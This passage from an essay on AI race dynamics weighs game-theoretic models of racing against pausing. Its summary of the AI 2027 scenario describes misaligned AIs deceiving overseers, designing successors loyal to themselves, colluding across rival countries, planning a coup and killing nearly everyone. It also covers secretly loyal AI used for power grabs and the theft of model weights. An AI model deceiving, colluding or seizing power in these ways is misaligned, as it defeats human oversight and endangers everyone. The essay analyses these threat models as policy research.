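When L is −9, holding back against a rival that races gives us −9 whether or not the rival keeps control. Only our own chance of winning and keeping control then matters, and we have that chance only if we race.

This also weakens the best argument for holding back alone, that it may lower the risk from the rival's AI. In Tan's example, V is 100, I is 10, D is 500 and the risk is 40% if we lead, so leading is worth −150. If we lose nothing from a rival's controlled victory (L = 0), holding back is better if it brings the risk below 30%. If we lose 100, the risk has to fall below 12.5%. If we lose 150 or more, holding back is no better than leading, even if the rival's AI becomes perfectly safe.

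Anyone who believes L equals −D should therefore see no benefit in helping a rival keep control of its AI. Someone who fears a Chinese victory but would still share safety research with Chinese developers must think L is better than −D.

L is an average over everything a victorious rival might do. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival would impose a tyranny as bad as loss of control, and counts the other possibilities as neutral. If D is 9, that person should set L at about −2.7. Aschenbrenner himself accepts that the Chinese Communist Party might behave responsibly with superintelligence, though he would not rely on it.

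Alexander thinks that even a victorious dictator would have little reason to oppress anyone. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against the owner of a superintelligence. He also expects so much wealth that rulers could let everyone live well while giving up almost nothing themselves. Aschenbrenner agrees that revolt would be impossible but draws the opposite conclusion. Alexander admits that his argument depends heavily on the ruler not being a sadist. Even if the first ruler were not a sadist, nobody could remove a later one who was.

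A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* similarly expected most people in charge of a superintelligence to produce very good futures in the long term, but thought those people's political enemies would probably fare worst in the short term. Those enemies include the leaders who decide whether a country races, so L may be much lower for a government than for its citizens. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that human extinction might be substantially worse than a rival's domination, which would keep L well above −D.

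### Whether coming first brings a decisive advantage

A rival can permanently impose its rule on other countries only if its AI gives it a decisive advantage. Donald Trump assumed that superintelligence would give the winner this advantage when he told the United Nations in September 2026, "Whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*).

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to argue that a small lead in superintelligence could be decisive. A coalition led by the United States defeated one of the world's largest armies in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost about 300 people, while Iraq lost at least 20,000. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If superintelligent AIs could do decades of military research in a few years, a lead of one or two years, or possibly a few months, might be as decisive.

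Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI could defeat an opponent that had only today's AI, but they doubt that it could defeat one only slightly behind. If AI improves through a long series of levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The follower can also steal the leader's model, since companies' security is not good enough to stop a determined state. As a last resort, the follower can sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

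Alexander reaches a similar view from the history of technology. Nobody came to rule everyone else by winning the electricity race, and every developed country now has electricity. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. But a country without stealth bombers had slightly worse bombers, and Alexander thinks a country two years behind in AI will likewise have slightly worse AI. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize a similar argument from 2025, that no threshold of capability will have sudden effects.

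The main objection to all of these arguments is that AI might improve itself so fast that a small lead becomes a huge one. Alexander answers that this would also make control hopeless, because developers could not correct the AI at one level before it reached the next. He complains that people who want to race treat AI as all-powerful when discussing China but as an ordinary technology when discussing safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that faster improvement makes loss of control more likely, and they add that an AI gives nobody a decisive advantage unless they control it.

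He passes too quickly over the cases between ordinary progress and an overnight leap. AI could improve fast enough to turn a one-year lead into a military advantage like the one in the Gulf War, yet slowly enough for people to test each version. Aschenbrenner hopes for roughly this pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic is some evidence of acceleration, but not of anything close to an overnight leap.

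### Nuclear weapons and other obstacles

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that not even superintelligence would let one nuclear power conquer another. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so it does not need a large economy to deter an invasion. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure.

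AI would change this only if it made possible either a first strike that disarmed the enemy or an almost perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse, while the defender could add decoys and choose hiding places at random. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. A country facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle small bombs into enemy cities or send them into enemy ports by underwater drone.

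Aschenbrenner expects the opposite on nearly every point. He thinks better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could turn out thousands of missile interceptors. Neither can test his prediction. But Fearon's case is easier to make, because the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive, while the attacker has to be confident of finding them all. His argument does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and it applies less strongly to places that a nuclear power considers marginal.

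Fearon also writes that if a superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, it would make little sense to race for it, because nobody could hold even their own government to account once that government had such power.

Fearon's argument makes a rival's victory less frightening, but it does little to reduce the danger from an escaped AI. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments have cities to lose, and an AI might have no cities or might not care about losing them. Fearon says he has no considered view on AIs that themselves threaten security. His argument is therefore a reason to move L closer to zero and leave D unchanged.

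Superintelligence would also have to turn its ideas into power. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless somebody changed how trials work. Fearon makes the same point about weapons. A brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until factories build it and an army learns to fight with it, which takes thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

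Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. But AI has improved so fast that these findings may soon be out of date. A government that feared for its survival might also push through obstacles that slow a hospital or a business.

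### Less to win and less to lose

If these doubts are right, both W and L are closer to zero than people who favour racing think. Suppose W falls from 1 to 0.5 and L rises from −1 to −0.5, while D stays at 9. The crossover then falls from 10% to about 5%. At p = 20%, a side has to be only 22% sure that its rival will hold back, rather than 44%, for holding back to be its own better choice.

*Against racing to AGI* makes a similar adjustment in a payoff table whose numbers only rank the outcomes. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone would get 4 if racing brought a decisive advantage, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 3 because they doubt that it would. A side then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

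The paper leaves the payoff for holding back against a racing rival at 0. But it argues elsewhere that losing is much less frightening if the winner cannot dominate the other countries and the losers may catch up, which is a reason to raise that payoff. If the payoff rose above 1, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced.

The case for racing weakens here even if every AI obeys its owner. In the earlier example from the model by Abraham and colleagues, first place was worth 10 and second place 2, and both countries accelerated despite a shared cost of 1. If first place is worth only 7 and second place is worth 5, accelerating alone gains a country 0.5 instead of 2. The same cost of 1 now outweighs that gain, even if it consists entirely of misuse and a greater risk of war, so both countries keeping to the slower pace is an equilibrium.

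## What a lead over rivals can and cannot buy

A lead can be useful even to a developer that could never dominate its rivals. It could do safety work before they catch up, and finish its AI only once it was confident of controlling it. Amodei's advice to deny autocracies chips and use the time gained to build more carefully is one such plan. If the plan works, coming first protects the winner, because the lead makes it less likely to lose control of its AI. But the leader has to finish the safety work before its rivals catch up, and has to be willing to give up its lead to do so.

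### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice a leader faces. Each team has a fixed level of skill at building AI and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

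A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e is enmity, a measure of how much each team minds losing. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − g, which is then roughly what it can expect to get. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The two are equal when

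s = g / e

This is the most safety the leader can choose before the follower would do better by overtaking. If g is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe.

For example, let g be 0.3 and e be 0.5. If the leader tries a safety level of 80%, the follower can win with 50%. That is worth 0.5 to the follower, compared with 0.4 for letting the leader win, so it overtakes. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 60%, where the follower gets 0.3 either way, and the chance of disaster is 40%. Other values give these chances of disaster:

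| Gap between the teams | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The follower never wins this race, but it makes the race dangerous because the leader has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

In the notation used so far, e is (W − L)/(W + D). Armstrong and colleagues plot their results for e = 1, where losing is as bad as disaster, and for e = 0.5, where disaster is worse. Later models, such as Tan's and Papenhausen's, let disaster be far worse than defeat. If W is 1, L is −1 and D is 9, e is only 0.2, so a leader with a gap of 0.2 can choose complete safety. But for someone who fears a permanent dictatorship, L might be −9, which would bring e back to 1.

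A larger D therefore makes the leader more careful in this model, although it cancels out in Tan's, where developers choose only whether to deploy an AI with a given risk. The teams here choose the level of risk itself, and a follower that cuts corners to overtake the leader is exposed to the extra danger it creates.

### Why more information and more teams can make things worse

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill, and for teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give the following average chances of disaster when each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1:

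| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| only their own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| everybody's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every case compared, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team in that position may gain nothing by cutting its precautions, since it may already be far ahead or hopelessly behind. When everyone's skill is known, the follower can see exactly how much it would have to cut its precautions to win, so the leader has to cut its own first to stay ahead.

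Adding teams also raises the risk in every row, mainly because the best two of five teams are usually closer together than two teams on their own. The exception is when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

The model's result about information concerns knowledge of who is ahead, but in a stag hunt each side needs to know whether the other is holding back. Inspectors could in principle confirm that a rival had stopped without revealing how close it had come to finishing, so the result does not necessarily count against the openness that agreements need.

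A larger weakness for this question is that the model assumes teams know exactly how much each precaution improves safety, which AI developers don't know. A developer in the lead has to work out how many months it has and then guess what it can achieve in that time.

### How long the leads are

Most 2026 estimates put China's best models four to nine months behind America's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download), China's GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in tests of hacking skills. The gap had been six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

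By late November, the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap, estimated at three to six months in September, might have grown to nine. On one index that combines many tests, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47.

How far China trails the United States in AI depends heavily on what one measures. Stanford University's annual AI Index, as Fortune (2026) reported in April, found that China had nearly closed the gap on a ranking based on which chatbot answers people prefer. Three months later, British and American government testers found a wide gap in hacking, a skill that would matter more in a conflict. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a test with 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser.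 The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases, and China's Kimi K3 in none.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Nobody outside the companies knows how far apart their unreleased models are.

The gaps between American companies are probably much shorter. According to Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, Google took the record from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and OpenAI took it back 16 days later, by margins smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. By November 2026 Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model on the index that Tom's Hardware cites.

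The United States may be seven months ahead of China while no American company is seven months ahead of its nearest competitor. A company that spent seven months on safety would probably lose first place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. The country can use its lead for safety work only if its companies slow down together, by agreement or because the government makes them.

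### How a follower shortens a lead

Chinese developers make up for some of their shortage of computing power through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that an advantage of about 16 to 1 in computing power for training should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts this to about six and a half months. ChinaTalk gives similar figures. Several leading Chinese developers deny that they depend on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

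The leader can defend its lead. Anthropic described stronger protections against distillation in October 2026, and the American government has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware gives both as reasons why the gap may be growing.

A pause also leaves followers with less to copy. If they then took twice as long to catch up, as in Gan's scenario, a seven-month lead could allow a pause of perhaps 14 months.

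Theft is a much greater danger to the plan because it can wipe out most of a lead in an afternoon. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, describes how this could happen in February 2027. Chinese spies inside OpenBrain, a fictional American company, use an insider's password to copy its best model from 25 servers at once, taking 4% from each so that no single transfer looks unusual. The company's monitoring detects something odd, but the active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

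A rival that steals the leader's model does not get the researchers who understand its faults. If the model is dangerous, two developers now have it, and the rival is in a hurry and knows less about it. The theft would be less alarming if the leader had already made the model safe, so a leader that plans to pause has good reason to improve its security first.

### How much safety fits into a lead

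Nobody knows how quickly safety research lowers p. Tan's assumption that risk falls steadily with time gives a rough idea of what would have to be true. Suppose the risk of losing control is 40% today, and the leader spends its whole lead on safety:

| Time for safety work | Risk if it halves every year | Risk if it halves every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 36% | 25% |
| 4 months | 32% | 16% |
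| 7 months | 27% | 8% |
| 14 months | 18% | 2% |

Reducing the risk to 10% takes two years at the slower rate of safety research and six months at the faster one. A leader with seven months would need research to progress at more than three times the slower rate to reach that level.

AI could provide that speed. If AI agents can do safety research as well as they do other AI research, they might do years of human work in a few months, and a short lead would be worth much more than it looks. This is the best argument for relying on a lead. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were gives it some support, since seven months now bring as much progress as 14 did before.

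However, that acceleration is in capability, and safety work may not keep up. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check the research that the company's AIs do in one day, and they rely on an older AI to help. The safety team cannot tell whether the AI is becoming more honest or better at lying. Conitzer raised this problem about automated alignment research, and a short lead makes it worse.

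Followers may speed up too. If AI does most of the research, a follower that steals or copies a good research AI can do research just as fast.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings for their scenario, which together give a worked example of a leader deciding whether to spend its lead. A scenario cannot show how likely anything is, but this one is specific enough to show what each step requires. They placed the leading Chinese developer, which they call DeepCent, about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, which was close to estimates of the actual gap.

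By October 2027, the stolen model has helped DeepCent get within two months of OpenBrain. OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-4, is doing most of the company's research, and the safety team suspects that it is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The evidence of misalignment is inconclusive, and slowing down would mean losing the lead.

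In one ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the AI misaligned, and Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. A month later, the Chinese company DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the race continues. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, eventually make a deal with each other at the expense of both countries. In 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone, even though the United States led throughout the race.

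In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They put the same questions to isolated copies of Agent-4 from different weeks. The copies cannot coordinate their lies, so their answers contradict each other, and OpenBrain finally has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. It then builds a weaker AI that reasons in plain English, so people can read its thoughts. The replacement speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

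OpenBrain uses up its two-month lead on safety work, but the work takes about three months. By December DeepCent's AI is about as capable as OpenBrain's, and OpenBrain does not have an aligned AI until January.

OpenBrain stays in the race only because the President has closed the AI projects of the five American companies trailing it and sold most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times what DeepCent has. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent down. Even so, when OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028, some researchers beg for more time but don't get it because DeepCent is close behind.

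The hopeful ending therefore depends on more than a lead. The researchers also find a working safety method within a few months, the government takes over the leader's domestic competitors, and the rival considers going to war but does not. According to an appendix, the ending is not a recommendation.

### What makes a leader stop

The two committees have the same lead and the same evidence, and they differ by a couple of votes. Public pressure and its members' own fear sway the second committee. The lead makes stopping possible without giving anyone a reason to stop.

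A longer lead might even make stopping less likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses a bigger gap to be safer because it knows that its AI is dangerous and wants the best chance of success. A leader would behave this way only if it believed its own safety team. OpenBrain's leaders, with a three-month lead, see a chance to win outright and think the danger is over, largely because the AI has supplied evidence to persuade them.

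The scenario also suggests that waiting for proof before slowing down is a poor rule, because a developer that waits may never get it. The evidence that convinced OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 came from experiments it could run only after it had slowed down.

A company could try to solve this by deciding in advance what would make it stop, and letting outsiders judge whether that point had come. But the promise would bind only that company, and a competitor that had made no such promise could carry on.

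Kokotajlo and colleagues no longer recommend relying on one country's lead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), in July 2026 they called for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown, in which several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence slowly and openly. Rodriguez and Cox describe the resulting scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. That decade is far longer than any lead estimated above, though it includes time for spreading the technology's power widely as well as for alignment, so it is not purely an estimate of how long safety work takes.

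### Stopping everyone who comes later

Suppose the leader builds a superintelligence that obeys it. Other developers are still a few months behind, and some of them may be less careful. If five of them also finished, each with an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one AI escaped would be 41%. The winner might be able to use its own AI to contain an escaped one, but it would be safer to stop the others from finishing.

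Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that once a race to build such AI has begun, it can end in only four ways:

- an agreement or an outside force stops it;
- one side builds the AI first and then stops the others;
- the racers destroy each other's ability to race;
- several racers carry on and reach superintelligence at about the same time.

People who favour racing hope for the second outcome, and Aguirre, like Gwern, asks how the winner would bring it about. Using military force would mean war, and cyberattacks would probably lead to war. He doesn't believe that the AI could persuade rival governments to give up, or that the winner could buy them out.

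Rivals would also notice that a country was close to building superintelligence. Aguirre argues that such a country threatens everyone if it can't control the AI, and threatens its rivals if it can. Either way, the rivals have a reason to steal or destroy the project, and several of them have nuclear weapons. He expects this to turn an attempt to win into the third outcome. In the fourth, the racers have had no time for careful work, so they either lose control of their AIs or keep control and face each other with enormously powerful weapons.

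Aguirre concludes that a race nobody stops will end in a catastrophic conflict or with AI as the winner. He is too quick to dismiss persuasion and payment. A government with an obedient superintelligence could offer a great deal, and a rival that expected to lose might accept. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still deter, the rival could also hold out for good terms. But buying off a rival still means reaching an agreement, only late and under threat. A winner that has to negotiate anyway should ask whether it could have had similar terms before anyone took the risk of building the AI.

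His argument also shows that a leader that pauses just short of superintelligence to work on safety still looks dangerous to its rivals, who can't easily tell a pause from a final push. In *AI 2027*, China becomes more afraid of the United States after the slowdown because it sees how much computing power OpenBrain has gathered.

In that ending, the winner doesn't stop its rival in time. DeepCent builds a misaligned superintelligence, and American diplomats offer to prove that it is misaligned, but China suspects a trick. OpenBrain's AI then makes a secret deal with DeepCent's that gives it a share of the resources of outer space. Two years later, a coup planned by the two AIs brings down the Chinese government. Americans are safe only because their AI is stronger and DeepCent's escaped AI was willing to bargain.

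### Whom an obedient AI obeys

Winning with control protects a country only if the people who control the AI use it in the country's interest. Earlier sections treated each side as a single player with a single W, but in practice particular people give the AI its orders.

*AI 2027* treats a power grab by the people who control the AI as a serious danger even when alignment succeeds. Some of the people running OpenBrain fantasise about taking over the world. A few executives and security staff could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them while it still appeared to serve the company and the government. They could then wait until the government, the army and the economy all depended on it. The President could likewise order that the AI obey the President personally. Either side might justify this as a way to stop the other from doing it first, so a race like the one between countries would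 also take place within the winning country.

Aschenbrenner's reason for fearing a foreign dictator applies to any country, regardless of its constitution. A country that replaces its soldiers and officials with AI loses the people who might refuse to take part in a coup.

In the scenario, several things prevent a coup. Would-be plotters fear that their allies or the AI might betray them. The safety team can read the AI's reasoning, so it would be hard to hide whom the AI is loyal to. The full committee in charge, which has 10 to 20 members, must approve any change to the AI's instructions, and every member can see what the others ask the AI. When an election comes, enough members want it to be fair, some on principle and some because they fear a whistleblower.

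These are sensible precautions, but a race makes them harder to keep because they slow decisions and require more people to know about a secret project. Leaders can cite the same emergency to justify both beating a rival and leaving out the legislature. In *AI 2027*, the Vice President defends the unelected committee by arguing that Congress would be too slow.

The possibility of a coup lowers W for an ordinary citizen. Suppose W is otherwise 1, L is −1 and D is 9, and there is a 30% chance that a small group at home would keep the AI for itself, which would be as bad for the citizen as a rival's victory. The citizen's W is then 0.4, and the crossover p* falls from 10% to about 4%. W may be higher than 1 for the people who expect to be in the small group, who are also the ones who decide whether to race.

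### Losing power by handing it over

People could also lose power without a coup, an escape or anyone intending it, by handing decisions to AI one at a time because it decides better. An official who consults a superhuman adviser does better than one who doesn't, and a company that lets AI manage its suppliers beats one that waits for a person to approve each order. Aguirre points out that people, companies and political parties compete with one another, as countries do, so they would all feel pressure to hand over decisions. In war, he expects generals to defer constantly to AI for fear of giving the enemy an advantage.

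In the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues, nearly everyone with access to OpenBrain's AI talks to it for hours every day. Some officials refuse, and colleagues who use it outperform them. OpenBrain must still formally approve the AI's major decisions, but it almost always does. That AI is misaligned and is exploiting people's trust. But people would have the same reasons to rely on a well-meaning one, and switching it off would be just as disruptive once nobody else knew how to do the work.

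This kind of loss is hard to include in p, because an AI might obey every order it received while people gave fewer and fewer orders that mattered. Aguirre thinks it is misleading to call an AI's recommendations "advice" when the recipient cannot follow the reasoning. That person couldn't rule out that the AI would have argued just as convincingly for the opposite choice.

The economy could have a similar effect on citizens. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives citizens some influence. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that AI and robots would soon do almost everything, and that taxes on AI companies would provide nearly all the government's income. They compare the result to a poor country with giant oil fields. A government in that position might still treat its people generously, as the one in their hopeful ending does, but it would no longer depend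 on them.

Slowing down would help with this danger by giving people time to decide which powers to keep and to write that into law. A leader that had used up its lead on alignment would have little time for this. In the hopeful ending, Americans start to debate the question only in 2029, after the AI has transformed the economy. Some suggest asking the AI what to do. Others reply that it could talk people into anything, so asking it would amount to letting it decide.

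## When rivals have reason to hold each other back

Two governments could both accept that winning the AI race may not protect them and still distrust each other completely, in which case any restraint would have to come from self-interest alone.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that self-interest could be enough to restrain rivals. They grant two assumptions that people who favour racing already make. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states know this and act rationally to protect their own survival, since otherwise China would have no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating.

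### A race that defeats its own purpose

A state trying to win would first risk a war, because its rivals would have reason to attack the project, as Aguirre also argues. They might not attack if they didn't understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no reason to race. Secrecy might also prevent an attack, though Soviet spies got into the original Manhattan Project. Or the rivals might hold off because they expected to win themselves, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have a lead they could use to work on safety.

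A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Like Alexander, the paper argues that AI would have to improve very suddenly to give anyone a decisive advantage, and that sudden improvement is also when control is hardest. The few people in charge of an obedient superintelligence could also use it for a coup at home.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers equally bad whether or not China stays in control. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But it would hold back if it believed that the chance of China going ahead was below 10%. The obstacle is therefore a lack of trust, and Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust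 dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

In this example, the United States has to be more than 90% sure that China won't race, which is a lot to ask. The paper nevertheless says that verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect, because it also counts the dangers of war and a coup. If these raised the total danger of racing to 50%, the United States would have to be only 50% sure.

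The argument depends heavily on states wanting only to survive. W is then zero, because winning gives a state nothing it would lack if nobody built the AI. The crossover p* = W/(W + D) is also zero, so joint restraint beats racing alone however small the risk of losing control. A government that also wanted to dominate its rivals or cure ageing would have a W above zero, and if p were low enough it would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. The paper therefore has a good answer to people who want to race purely for safety's sake, but a weaker one to those who want what else winning would bring.

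### How bad losing control has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put a price on the prize and work out how much worse than that losing control has to be before a state should pause. Each of two states either races or pauses. A state may win safely, lose safely to its rival, or suffer a catastrophe along with everybody else. Four quantities decide what it should do:

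- the capability gap, which is zero when the rivals are equal;
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything and a safe loss is worth nothing;
- the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe win, so that a cost of 4 means it is four times as bad as a safe win is good;
- technological uncertainty, which the paper describes as doubt about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence.

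The paper's formulas always produce a winner, so the last quantity measures how much luck, rather than capability and speed, decides who wins.

Pausing means halting long enough to make the AI completely safe, after which somebody still builds it. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on expert surveys, including Grace's.

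Suppose the rivals are equal, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, at 0.1. If both race or both pause, each wins half the time, but a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time. The formulas give these payoffs:

| We | Our rival | Cost of losing control = 1 | Cost = 4 | Cost = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| race | pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| pause | pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
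| race | races | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| pause | races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

When the cost is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, a world Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". When the cost is 4, each state does best by doing what the other does, which they call "Trust". When the cost is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, though only slightly if the rival races. They call this "Safe Harmony".

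The boundaries between these worlds come from comparing the gains from racing with its risks. Against a rival that pauses, racing raises our chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points, from 50% to 69.5%, and raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3%. Pausing is therefore better if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times (19.5/12.3) as bad as a safe win is good.

Against a rival that races, pausing achieves much less. It cuts our chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18.2%, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%, because the rival will probably win and may lose control itself. We should pause only if the cost is above about 8.9. Both thresholds fall if luck matters more or if the loser keeps part of the prize:

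| Equal rivals, 15% risk from racing | Pause if the rival pauses, once the cost is above | Pause even if the rival races, once the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| uncertainty 0.1, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| uncertainty 0.2, winner takes everything | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| uncertainty 0.1, a safe loss is worth 30% of a safe win | 0.8 | 5.9 |

More uncertainty favours pausing because speed then counts for less. At 0.2, racing against a rival that pauses wins only 68% of the time.

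These costs are measured relative to life under a victorious rival, whereas the earlier notation uses a world without superintelligence as its baseline. Dividing D + L by W − L converts the earlier values into these costs. With W at 1, L at −1 and D at 9, the cost is 4, which puts equal rivals in the Trust world when uncertainty is low and in Safe Harmony when uncertainty is 0.2. If L is −3, the cost falls to 1.5, and both sides race when uncertainty is low. If L is −9, the cost is zero. Fear of the rival can therefore destroy an agreement to pause, as in the first RAND model, because somebody still wins in the end.

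In the model, pausing removes the risk entirely, which makes a pause look better than a real one would be. If a pause still left a 5% risk, the first threshold for equal rivals at low uncertainty would rise from 1.6 to about 2.0. The second would fall from 8.9 to about 6.3, because a less thorough pause gives up less speed.

In the model, a state moves faster if it accepts more risk. If racing carried a 30% risk instead of 15%, the first threshold would fall to about 0.6, making it easier for the states to pause together, and the second would rise to about 21, making it harder for one to pause alone.

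Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public have come to see losing control as a worse outcome since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This is weak evidence about where any government stands, because a poll showing that most people are worried doesn't show whether a president thinks losing control is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues also accept that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present.

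### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Unequal rivals can end up in a fourth world, which the paper calls "Subversion". Suppose the capability gap is 0.2, uncertainty is 0.1 and the winner still takes everything. At equal speeds, the leader would win 88% of the time and the laggard 12%. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, those chances become 62% and 38%.

If the laggard is racing, pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning safely by 12.6 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 5.7%. The leader therefore does better by pausing if losing control is more than about 1.35 times as bad as winning safely is good. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning safely by 20 points and the chance of catastrophe by 5.7 points, so the laggard keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between the two ratios, the leader pauses, the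 laggard races, and neither would gain by switching.

By holding back, the leader more than triples its rival's chance of winning, but it is still better off than if both had raced. Its restraint lowers the total risk because it will probably still finish first, and do so safely. This case meets the condition under which the shared loss does not cancel.

Above a cost of 3.6, the leader and the laggard both pause, and neither needs to trust the other. The laggard knows that the leader will pause regardless, and it prefers to pause in response. Equal rivals both pause only above a cost of 8.9, so a clear lead can make restraint easier. But nobody knows how many months of lead a gap of 0.2 represents, and a president would find it hard to defend a policy that gave China a 38% chance of winning.

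### Firms that watch each other and adjust

States in this model choose once, but real developers can speed up or slow down every month while watching what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh study two such firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in institutions, advances at a constant speed that the firms cannot change. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, so a follower adds nothing to it. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

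The paper compares two simple strategies. In racing, a firm always goes at full speed. In pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and a firm that is ahead waits for its rival, sometimes after running ahead for a while. Once the firms are level, they wait for safety to catch up if necessary, then advance together only as fast as safety does.

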